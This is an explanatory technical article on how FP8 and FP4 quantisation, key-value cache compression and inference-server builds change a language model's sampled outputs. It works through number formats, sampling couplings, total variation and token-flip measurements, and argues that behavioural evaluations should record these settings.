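# How FP8 and FP4 Quantisation and Inference Server Versions Change Sampled Model Outputs, and Why Evaluations Should Pin Them

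## Number formats, the key-value cache and the inference server

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested the language model Qwen3 4B on the same 198 graduate-level science questions under two inference servers, with the same 16-bit weights and a temperature of zero. The model answered 38.89 per cent correctly under llama.cpp and 34.85 per cent under SGLang, a net difference of eight questions.

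The two servers each scored 90.45 per cent on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Both used the same GPU, prompt template and decoding settings throughout, but their software differed. For example, llama.cpp reads the weights from a converted file and keeps its intermediate sums in 32 bits.

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training, and a procedure for computing with them. Developers release most open models in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The operator who runs a model can round its weights to eight or four bits (quantisation) and compress the key-value cache, the memory that the model builds up as it processes text. The operator must also choose an inference server, the program that runs the model, and a release of that program. Each of these choices slightly changes the arithmetic that produces the probabilities behind the model's words, so an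 answer can change without any retraining.

### From text to a sampled token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model passes the text through a few dozen layers, most of whose work is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, and ends with one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

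pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. The ratio of two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so only the gaps between logits matter, and adding the same amount to every logit has no effect.

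The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At T = 0 the formula divides by zero, so by convention the program takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the outputs of hosted models still vary at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding should make them repeatable. Each distribution depends on the tokens already chosen, so one early difference can lead to more differences later in the answer.

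### How the formats spend their bits

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent field e and a mantissa field m. With M mantissa bits, its value is

± 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m / 2^M)

The exponent sets a format's range, and the mantissa sets how many values it has between consecutive powers of two. In E4M3, for example, the bits 0 0101 101 give an exponent of 5 − 7 = −2 and a mantissa of 5/8, so the value is (1 + 5/8) × 2⁻² = 0.40625. The next value down is 0.375.

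| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Worst rounding error for normal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 0.4% |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 11% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁶ | 6% |
| FP4 E2M1 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 20% |

Each format has a few evenly spaced "subnormal" values between zero and its smallest normal value. The catalogue of number formats in *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) describes BF16 as the upper half of a 32-bit float (FP32). BF16 therefore keeps FP32's full range but has less precision.

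Engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel designed both 8-bit encodings. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes from its input) and E5M2 for the gradients used in training. In work on running trained models, "FP8" therefore mostly means E4M3. The designers gave E4M3 no codes for infinity and used the freed bit patterns for ordinary numbers, which raised its maximum from 240 to 448.

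The largest FP8 value differs between chips. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization*, the documentation for running models on its Trainium chips, gives a maximum of 240 for Trainium 2 and 448 for Trainium 3. Chips and software can also handle overflow differently. Vasilev notes that an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under one convention and "not a number" under another, and that the open specification for these formats permits both.

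FP4 has only fifteen distinct values for storing a model's numbers: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

### Scale factors and calibration

Most weights in a language model are small fractions, and FP4 has nothing between 0 and 0.5. The software therefore stretches or shrinks the numbers before it rounds them. It chooses a scale factor s, divides by it, rounds to the nearest value in the format, and stores s alongside so that it can multiply back later. The usual choice is

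s = (largest magnitude among the values) / (largest value of the format)

so that the biggest number lands on 448 in E4M3 or on 6 in FP4. (Some programs store the reciprocal and multiply by it first, which comes to the same thing.) The scheme costs little in a matrix multiplication, because the factor comes out of the sum: the hardware multiplies and adds the small numbers and applies the scale once at the end.

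The next decision is how many numbers share a factor. The coarsest common option is one factor per tensor (an array such as a weight matrix). A single setting for the whole model can fail. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to FP8, including the connections that carry values past each layer, no single exponent bias suited every tensor. A finer option than per-tensor scaling is one factor per attention head, which is one of the parallel units that split up a model's attention calculation.

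FP4 needs much finer scaling, with one scale factor for each short block of neighbouring values. Two competing formats do this, and both store their values as E2M1.

MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values. Each block's scale factor is an 8-bit number with no mantissa, so it can only be a power of two. NVFP4, which NVIDIA introduced for its Blackwell GPUs, uses blocks of 16 values and stores the scale factor as an E4M3 number, which has three mantissa bits. An NVFP4 block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

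NVFP4's finer block factors have a narrower range than power-of-two factors, so NVFP4 adds a second, 32-bit factor for the whole tensor. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025), the tensor-wide factor first scales all the values into the range the block factors can handle, and each block factor then scales its sixteen values into FP4's range. *SharQ* (2026) gives the typical target for the tensor's largest magnitude as 2,688, the product of the largest FP4 value (6) and the largest block factor (448).

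The software can set the scale for weights from the largest magnitude in the model file. Activations and the keys and values in the model's attention memory depend on the prompt, so their scale must come from another source. *Quantized KV Cache*, a manual page for the widely used inference engine vLLM, describes three options. The engine can leave every scaling factor at 1.0, estimate the factors once at start-up from a batch of random tokens, or read them from a model file calibrated beforehand on real text.

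The manual recommends the last. AWS advises against factors of 1.0 except for debugging, but Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested that setting on several models in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* and consider it a sound starting point. They suggest calibration when accuracy drops persistently. Their models ran on different hardware and kernels from Amazon's, so both recommendations may be right for their own setups. The label "FP8 cache" is not enough for comparing two runs, because it doesn't specify the scale factors.

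### One vector rounded by hand

For example, a block might contain the neighbouring numbers 0.14, −0.40, 0.80 and 1.5, with all its other values smaller than 1.5 in magnitude. E4M3 can hold these numbers with a scale factor of 1. For FP4, the factor is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. Dividing by it gives 0.56, −1.6, 3.2 and 6. The nearest FP4 values are 0.5, −1.5, 3 and 6, and multiplying back gives 0.125, −0.375, 0.75 and 1.5. In the next two cases, the last number is instead an outlier, first 6 and then 24.

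| Case | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| FP8 E4M3, factor 1 | 0.1406 | −0.4063 | 0.8125 | 1.5 |
| FP4, factor 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| FP8 E4M3, last number 6 | 0.1406 | −0.4063 | 0.8125 | 6 |
| FP4, last number 6, factor 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| FP4, last number 24, factor 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The outlier itself survives in every row, but in FP4 its neighbours lose precision. The shared factor has to grow until the outlier fits, which widens the gaps between representable numbers, and any value below half the smallest step rounds to zero. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, call this region the dead zone. It covers everything smaller than 0.25 / 6, or one twenty-fourth, of the block's maximum. They also note that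 activations in language models contain outliers up to about a hundred times the average magnitude. One such outlier can therefore make most of its block round to zero.

Smaller blocks limit the damage from an outlier to the other values in its block, of which there are fifteen in NVFP4 and thirty-one in MXFP4. E4M3 has a much wider range than FP4 and keeps its full three mantissa bits for values down to about 1/28,000 of the maximum, so a single scale factor for a whole tensor is often enough in FP8.

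With a maximum of 1.5, the ideal factor was a power of two, so both FP4 formats gave the same result. They differ when the maximum is 1.2, which makes the ideal factor 0.2. NVFP4 stores the nearest E4M3 number, 0.203125 (leaving its tensor-wide factor at 1), and the 1.2 comes back as about 1.219. MXFP4 has to use either 0.125 or 0.25. With 0.25, the scaled value is 4.8, which rounds to 4, and the 1.2 comes back as 1.0. With 0.125, the scaled value is 9.6, which exceeds the largest FP4 value, so it is clipped to 6 and the 1.2 comes back as 0.75. NVIDIA also notes that when the power of two is larger than necessary, a block may never use the values 4 and 6.

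### Weights, activations and the cache are separate choices

People describe a model as "running in FP8" or "in FP4" when they may mean any of three things.

In the first case, only the weights are stored in the small format. The file is smaller and the GPU has less to read, but the program expands the weights to 16 bits before it multiplies. The weights are rounded once, when someone prepares the file, so they contain the same errors for every prompt.

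An operator can also quantise the activations. Engineers write W4A4 for four-bit weights and activations, and W4A16 for four-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Quantising both increases speed because the chip can multiply the low-precision numbers directly. NVIDIA lists FP4 matrix arithmetic as four times as fast as BF16 on its GB200 chips and six times as fast on the GB300. However, the activations change with every prompt, and so do their rounding errors and the outliers that set the scale factors.

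When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for it. For every later token, the layer compares that token's query vector with all the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of the matching values. The program stores the keys and values in the key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache's precision is independent of the precision of the weights. Kübler and colleagues, for instance, ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in all four combinations of BF16 or FP8 weights and activations with a BF16 or FP8 cache.

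An "FP8 cache" can mean two different computations. Amazon's version of vLLM rounds keys and values to FP8 for storage and converts them back to BF16 before using them. Standard vLLM with the Flash Attention 3 kernel also converts the queries to FP8 and runs the attention arithmetic in FP8. The user sets the same option, `fp8`, in both. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques) explains that a third scheme, TurboQuant, compresses only the storage, to three or four bits. vLLM can also exempt chosen layers from cache quantisation, so one model may mix precisions.

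### Why operators compress the cache

The cache grows with every token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are the heads that keep their own keys and values, and there are often fewer of them than query heads. The head dimension is the length of each vector. AWS calculates the cache size for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 64. In BF16, which uses two bytes per value, each token needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 73,728 bytes. A conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 9.66 GB in BF16 and 4.83 GB in FP8.

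This is for a single user. Eight such conversations in BF16 would take 77 GB, leaving little of an 80 GB GPU's memory for the weights.

These figures are an upper bound, because they assume that every layer attends to the full text. In the GPT-OSS models, some layers attend only to a short window, of 128 tokens in the 20-billion-parameter version, and need to cache only those tokens. Beam relies more heavily on short windows. It has 52 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, so the formula gives 213 GB for its maximum context of a million tokens. But only about one layer in six attends to the full text, and the rest keep 512 tokens each, so the real figure is roughly 36 GB. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve that.

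A smaller cache saves memory and also speeds up generation, because the GPU must read a large part of the cache back from memory to produce each new token. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B under load, on requests of about 20,000 tokens, and found that switching to an FP8 cache raised output from 450 to 518 tokens a second. Operators who serve long documents or long chains of reasoning therefore have an obvious reason to use an FP8 cache.

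### What a serving stack contains

The inference engine is the program that carries all this out. Pape and colleagues define it as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model (the architecture of nearly all current language models) and generate completions. They counted 200 of them in January 2026: 121 libraries that users run on their own machines, 51 managed platforms, and 28 routers that pass requests to other providers.

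The serving stack is the engine and everything around it that can affect the output. It starts with the exact model file, or checkpoint. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, and a chat template wraps the user's message in the markers that the model saw in training. A scheduler groups requests from several users into batches. Kernels, the routines that run on the GPU, do the multiplications and the attention, and the same operation often has several interchangeable kernels. A prefix cache may reuse stored keys and values when two prompts begin with the same tokens. The sampler applies the temperature and any penalties before it draws a token. The GPU, its driver and its mathematical libraries form the bottom layer.

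Some of these parts change the prompt the model receives, and others change only the results of the arithmetic. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, separated these effects by adding software one layer at a time. They ran small models through the Hugging Face library directly, then through its convenience wrapper, then with the LangChain toolkit on top. All three routes used the same model object in memory. The wrapper changed no scores under greedy decoding. LangChain did change scores, and because the underlying arithmetic was identical, the researchers attributed the changes to how it handles the prompt.

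The choice of kernel affects the model's arithmetic. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports tests in which changing the attention kernel within a single engine altered the generated text on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

Between vLLM releases 0.10.2 and 0.19.1, developers changed how its FP8 attention kernel adds partial sums on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs but kept the name of the option that turns FP8 on. Two laboratories using different releases could therefore copy the same command from the same paper and run different arithmetic. Only the exact build, meaning the version with its compiled kernels and dependencies, identifies what ran.

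### What a behavioural evaluation reports

A behavioural evaluation samples a model's responses to a set of prompts, has a person or a program classify each response, and reports how often some behaviour occurred. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, states that the model refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training) report an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that obtain the forbidden content. The quantity behind all such figures is an average of probabilities:

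rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ P(behaviour | prompt i)

Each probability depends on the next-token distributions at each step, and therefore on the number formats and the server build. The evaluator estimates these probabilities from samples. With 1,000 independent responses and a true rate near 89 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point from chance alone.

The refusal rate can stay the same even when many responses change, so Verma separates differences in text from differences in task results. Suppose a new build changes the outcome on 60 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If 30 change from refusal to compliance and 30 change the other way, the refusal rate does not change. If the split is 50 and 10, it falls by four percentage points.

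## How a small numerical error changes a sampled answer

Rounded weights, a compressed cache and a different kernel all affect the sampled text by changing the logits. The effect of a given change in the logits does not depend on which of these caused it.

### From logits to probabilities

Suppose an error adds a small amount δᵢ to the logit of each token i. To a first approximation, the token's probability then changes by

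Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ × (δᵢ − δ̄) / T

where δ̄ is the probability-weighted average of the errors over the vocabulary. With only two candidate tokens, the formula becomes p(1 − p) times the change in the gap between their logits, divided by T. At T = 1, widening the gap by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but it raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this effect on real hardware in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each on four open models, batching them with other prompts so that the arithmetic varied slightly between runs. The logits fluctuated by about the same amount at every level of probability, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90 per cent varied in probability by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs,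 and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent.

At many steps in generating a text, only one token is plausible, for example when the model is halfway through a word. A small numerical error has almost no effect at these steps, but it can change the sampled token where several tokens are plausible.

### One draw from three tokens

A toy vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show what happens at such a step.

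| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (p) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Quantised (q) | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.041 | +0.095 | −0.051 |

The standard measure of the distance between two such distributions is the total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ × (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.03

Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here that event is "the token is B", which has probability 0.30 in one version and 0.33 in the other.

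In this example, both versions use the same random number u, between 0 and 1, to pick a token. The full-precision version picks A if u is below 0.50, B if it is between 0.50 and 0.80, and C above that. The quantised version's boundaries are 0.48 and 0.81. The two versions pick different tokens when u falls between 0.48 and 0.50 or between 0.80 and 0.81, which happens in 3 per cent of draws.

A coupling is an arrangement that links two random choices in this way. The total variation is the lowest probability of differing choices that any coupling can achieve. The interval method reached that minimum here only because of the order of the tokens. With the order A, C, B, the boundaries would lie at 0.50 and 0.70 in one version and at 0.48 and 0.67 in the other, and the choices would differ in 5 per cent of draws.

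If the full-precision and quantised versions each used their own random numbers, they would disagree in about 62 per cent of draws. Two separate draws from the full-precision version disagree equally often, so a mismatch between two samples drawn with different random numbers is not evidence of quantisation.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A seed is the starting value of a program's random number generator, and reusing it should produce the same random numbers. In the example, reusing the seed keeps u the same, but the boundaries can still move. If u lands between a boundary's old and new positions, the sampled token changes.

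Programs also differ in how they use random numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that some use the interval method, while vLLM and most other modern engines use the Gumbel-max method. These engines draw a separate random number gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and pick the token with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ. This gives each token exactly its softmax probability, but a seed that picks A under one method may pick C under the other, even when the logits are identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that changing the order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers.

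Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, worked out how well the Gumbel method couples two distributions. An equivalent version draws a uniform random number uᵢ for each token and picks the token with the smallest −ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ, which is exponential noise. When two samplers share this noise,

P(same token) ≥ (1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

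For a total variation of 0.03, the samplers therefore disagree in at most 5.8 per cent of draws, nearly twice the minimum. The exact probability of agreement is

P(same token) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ / pⱼ, qᵢ / qⱼ)

where the outer sum runs over the tokens that both versions can produce. For the three tokens above, this gives a disagreement of 3.1 per cent. In Daliri and colleagues' experiments with Google's Gemma models, too, Gumbel sampling often came close to the best possible coupling. A shared seed thus makes the choices agree about as often as they can, but it cannot remove the disagreement that the total variation requires.

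Karvonen and colleagues generated text with one configuration, then checked which token a reference configuration with the same seed would have picked at each position. When the first configuration used an FP8 cache, 96 to 97 per cent of tokens matched. When the researchers instead gave it a different seed, 76 to 85 per cent still matched, because at so many positions one token is much more likely than the rest.

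### From one token to a whole answer

Once two answers differ by one token, the rest may not match at all. If the total variation is d at every step and the samplers use the best coupling for each token, the chance that the answers stay identical over n tokens is (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Total variation per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| 0.001 | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
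| 0.01 | 60.5% | 0.7% | effectively 0 |

At a distance of 0.01, half of all pairs have diverged by the 69th token, and only about 0.7 per cent are still identical after 500 tokens. A long chain of reasoning can be thousands of tokens long, so many pairs differ even at a distance of 0.0001.

The 0.7 per cent figure assumes that every answer has 500 tokens, that the distance is 0.01 at every step, and that the samplers draw fresh random numbers each time. Real distances vary. Variation within an answer lowers the figure slightly. If 50 steps have a distance of 0.10 and the other 450 have zero, the average is still 0.01, but 0.5 per cent of the pairs stay identical. Variation between prompts can raise the figure greatly. If half the prompts have a distance of zero throughout and the other half have 0.02, the average is again 0.01, but just over half of the pairs stay identical. The average distance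 over a test set therefore does not determine how many answers change.

The surviving share also depends on the coupling, and falls from 0.7 to 0.005 per cent in the worst case for shared Gumbel noise. Matching whole answers directly can keep more of them identical than matching one token at a time, as *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) points out for a technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Suppose one version picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 at each of two steps, and the other version has the probabilities reversed. Matching token by token keeps 4/9 of the two-token answers identical. But AB and BA are equally likely under both versions, so a coupling that pairs whole answers can keep 6/9 identical. No ordinary sampler does this, because it would need the other version's probabilities for complete answers.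 The 0.7 per cent is therefore the ceiling for samplers that work one token at a time, under the stated assumptions.

### Different answers and different behaviour rates

Many different texts count as the same behaviour, such as a refusal. In the three-token example, suppose that A and B both begin a refusal and C begins a compliant answer. With a shared random number, 3 per cent of draws give a different token, but the compliance rate falls only from 20 to 19 per cent, because most of the changes swap one refusal for another. If B were the compliant token instead, the rate would rise by three percentage points, which is the total variation and therefore the largest possible change in the probability of any event.

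The same reasoning applies to complete answers. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, treat each possible answer as a single outcome and define the total variation distance between two versions of a model over all possible answers. The rate of any behaviour on a prompt can differ between the versions by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.04, the refusal rate, jailbreak rate or accuracy on that prompt can differ by at most four percentage points.

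Small distances per token do not guarantee a small distance for the whole answer. What they give is an upper bound:

TV(whole answers) ≤ the sum over all steps of the expected per-token distance

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), a paper on generating text under formal constraints, proves the bound using a chain of hybrids of the two models. Hybrid k generates its first k tokens with one model and the rest with the other. Neighbouring hybrids differ only in which model generates one token, so the distance between them is the expected distance between the models at that step. The ends of the chain are the two original models, and the distance between them is at most the sum of these distances.

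At 0.01 per token, the sum reaches 1 after 100 tokens. No probability can change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for longer answers.

Two invented models illustrate the range of possible effects. The first always refuses a certain request, in 500 tokens, and at each step it chooses between two synonyms with equal probability. Quantisation changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, a distance of 0.01. When the samplers match the answers token by token, at least 99.3 per cent of the answers differ somewhere from the originals, but the refusal rate stays at 100 per cent.

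The second model starts to comply, but at every step it has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking off and refusing. Over 500 tokens it refuses 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39 per cent of the time. If quantisation raises the chance to 1.1 per cent per step, the distance is again 0.01, but the refusal rate rises to 99.6 per cent. Even an increase to 0.2 per cent, a distance of only 0.001, raises the refusal rate to 63 per cent. The per-token distance measures how far the probabilities moved, but whether the rate of a behaviour changes depends on whether the shifts favour that behaviour and continue to do so over many steps.

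An evaluator who can read the log-probabilities of both versions can estimate the whole-answer distance directly. Price and colleagues' method samples answers from one version, computes the probability p(x) of each answer x under that version and q(x) under the other, and averages 1 − q(x)/p(x), counting negative values as zero. By their formula, 738 answers give an estimate within 0.05 of the true distance with 95 per cent confidence, however long the answers are. The method requires exact log-probabilities, and an evaluator who found a large distance still could not tell from it which behaviours had changed.

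Sharing random numbers between the two versions changes how their answers pair up but not either version's own rate, and it can make a difference between the rates easier to detect. If B is the behaviour of interest in the three-token example, the difference between one draw from each version has a variance of 0.431 when the draws are independent and 0.029 when they share u, so a test with the shared u needs about one fifteenth as many draws. The benefit is smaller for long answers, because they soon diverge. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found that comparing similar models on benchmarks with shared random numbers needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples.

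In head-to-head comparisons, however, the score itself depends on whether the models share random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 questions from six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-bit version of it. The original and the 8-bit version both ranked first when each used its own random numbers. When they shared random numbers, they tied more often and only the original ranked first.

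### Changes in the top token

Under greedy decoding, the output changes only when an error makes a different token the most probable, which is called a token flip. A flip requires a total variation distance of at least half the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. In the three-token example, A leads B by 0.20, so a distance below 0.10 cannot cause a flip, and greedy decoding returns A in both versions.

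Reports on quantised models usually give another measure, the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence has a practical advantage over total variation because its value for whole answers is exactly the sum of the expected KL divergences for each token. But it becomes infinite if one version can produce a token that the other cannot, which easily happens when the sampler keeps only the 20 or 30 most likely tokens.

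For the three tokens, the KL divergence is 0.0021. If every probability moves only half as far, the total variation halves to 0.015, but the KL divergence drops to about a quarter, 0.0005. The reason lies in its expansion for small changes Δᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ:

KL ≈ −Σᵢ Δᵢ + ½ × Σᵢ Δᵢ² / pᵢ

The first sum is zero because the changes in the tokens' probabilities add up to zero, so only the squared terms remain. An error of size ε in the logits therefore produces a total variation proportional to ε and a KL divergence proportional to ε².

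The number of flips is also proportional to ε. A position flips when the error closes the gap between the top two logits. If gaps of every small size are about equally common, doubling the error doubles the number of gaps it can close. Flips should then be proportional to total variation and to the square root of the KL divergence.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included rounded weights, a quantised cache, deleted weights, deleted layers and random noise. Felicio fed each copy and its original the same fixed text, a method called teacher forcing, and compared their next-token distributions at each position. The share of positions with a flip, divided by the average total variation, had a median of 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies fell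 between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy at an average distance of 0.01 thus changes the top token at about 1 per cent of positions. The best coupling would change a similar share of draws, so greedy decoding gives little extra protection on average.

The square-root law for the KL divergence held well within a single model and text collection, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and collections. Most of this variation comes from averaging before taking the root. If every position has a KL divergence of 0.01, the average root is 0.1. If a quarter of the positions have 0.04 and the rest have none, the average divergence is the same, but the average root is 0.05 and there are about half as many flips. Mathematics answers resemble this uneven case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across models and texts, the copy with more flips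 had the lower KL divergence in 11 per cent of cases and the lower total variation in 1 per cent. Within one model and text, the KL divergence almost never ranked the copies in the wrong order.

Flips and total variation have been nearly equal in experiments, but this is not guaranteed. The proven bound allows several times more flips than Felicio counted, and in a later test the ratio between flips and total variation fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code. That test also included an FP8 kernel, but the kernel produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs, so the near-equality remains untested for FP8.

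The flip rate also doesn't show whether the answers get better or worse. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from the model Gemma 3 4B at the same KL divergence. Their flip rates on school mathematics problems were nearly the same, but one method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Fixed shifts and fluctuating noise

Rounding a model's weights shifts its probabilities in the same way each time it receives the same prompt, so drawing more samples does not average out the shift. Other errors vary from run to run and can average out over many runs. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, for example, the other prompts in the batch affected the order of the arithmetic.

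Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is 30 per cent at full precision and 33 per cent after quantisation. With 1,000 samples from each version, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so the gap is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 samples from each, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the true gap is still three points, because extra samples make the estimates more precise without reducing the effect of quantisation.

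If the probability instead varies randomly between 28 and 32 per cent from one draw to the next, the rate in a large sample still converges on 30 per cent, even though the noise changes individual answers.

This argument holds only if errors are independent from one draw to the next. If they are not, the refusal rate can change even when the average chance of refusing per step stays the same. In the earlier example, a model with a 0.1 per cent chance per step of breaking off to refuse did so in 39 per cent of answers. If the chance is instead zero throughout half of the answers and 0.2 per cent throughout the other half, the refusal rate is 32 per cent. Fu and colleagues found larger fluctuations in larger batches, so the noise may also depend on how busy the server is.

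Price and colleagues repeated their queries to separate a fixed shift from noise. They compared several attention kernel settings, and two of the comparisons looked almost alike from single queries. The first was between an automatic setting and a kernel named cuDNN. As they averaged more repetitions, the estimated distance shrank to the noise floor, which is the distance measured by the same method between two runs of one configuration. The automatic setting had been selecting cuDNN. The second comparison was between two different kernels, and the estimated distance settled at a positive value.

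The shift from quantisation is fixed for each prompt, so adding samples does not average it out. It varies between prompts, so a larger and more varied set of prompts can average out shifts that point in different directions. Adding prompts cannot remove a common tendency, such as a push towards compliance on most harmful requests. Felicio found that compression narrowed the top token's lead in a median of 50.4 per cent of cases, about as often as it widened it. That figure covers tokens of every kind, so shifts on the few tokens that decide between refusing and complying could still mostly favour one outcome.

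## Token-by-token comparisons of quantised and full-precision models

When two versions of a model each write their own answer, the answers soon diverge, and any later difference between their probabilities may come from the text rather than the number format. Teacher forcing, the method Felicio used, avoids this by giving both versions the same text. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) describes the procedure for a four-bit attention cache. The model first answers each prompt with a BF16 cache and its normal sampler, and the program stores the answer and the next-token distribution at every step. The model then processes the same prompt with an FP4 cache. At each step it computes a new distribution from the compressed cache, but the program appends the stored token instead of sampling a new one.

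Both runs therefore condition on identical text at every position, so the remaining differences come from the arithmetic, including rounding errors in the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The method also needs less test data than a benchmark, because it gives a measurement at every token rather than one right or wrong answer per question. In the *BitDecoding-FP4* tests, four cache configurations ranked in the same order by KL divergence as by accuracy on MRCR, a long-context benchmark. The new cache had a tenth of the KL divergence of an existing NVFP4 cache and recovered 7.8 of the 10.0 MRCR points that the existing one had lost.

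KL figures from different papers are hard to compare because they cover different numbers of tokens. *BitDecoding-FP4* counts only the 128 most likely tokens at each step, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) count ten in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, and *SHq* (2026), a paper on a method for rounding weights, counts the whole vocabulary. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) adds that the shorter lists need a special rule for tokens missing from one version's list, because those tokens would otherwise make the divergence infinite. Top-token agreement, the share of positions where both versions rank the same token first, is easier to compare, although it also depends on the text.

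### Agreement figures for four-bit models

Beam's developers used teacher forcing to choose between four ways of converting the model to NVFP4. Most of the weights in Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, are in "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process each token. The recipe they released rounds the experts' weights and activations and leaves attention in BF16. They fed each version 64 agentic sequences of 32,768 tokens, with a BF16 cache throughout.

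The released recipe chooses each block's scale factor to minimise the error in the layer's output. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this recipe gave a mean KL divergence from BF16 of 0.0290 and a top-token agreement of 96.82 per cent. The usual choice, setting the scale from the block's largest magnitude, gave 0.0315 and 96.66 per cent. The released recipe has 8 per cent less KL divergence but only 5 per cent fewer token flips, roughly as the square-root relation predicts. Rounding the remaining feed-forward weights as well raised the divergence to 0.0308 and made the file only 0.5 per cent smaller.

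Even the best recipe changes the top token at about one position in 31. This average seems to cover whole sequences, since 64 × 32,768 is about 2.1 million, the number of tokens the team scored. If so, it includes instructions and tool output that Beam would never generate.

Helcig and colleagues tested integer formats that use a different number of bits in each layer. They generated answers to 15 prompts with the original Qwen3-8B, using greedy decoding, then fed the resulting 6,531 tokens to a quantised copy with 5.70 bits per weight. The copy's top token matched the original's at 98.1 per cent of positions. The researchers describe the mismatches as small changes of style, such as synonyms and punctuation, with no factual errors. However, there were only about 120 mismatches, too few to rule out rare changes of substance.

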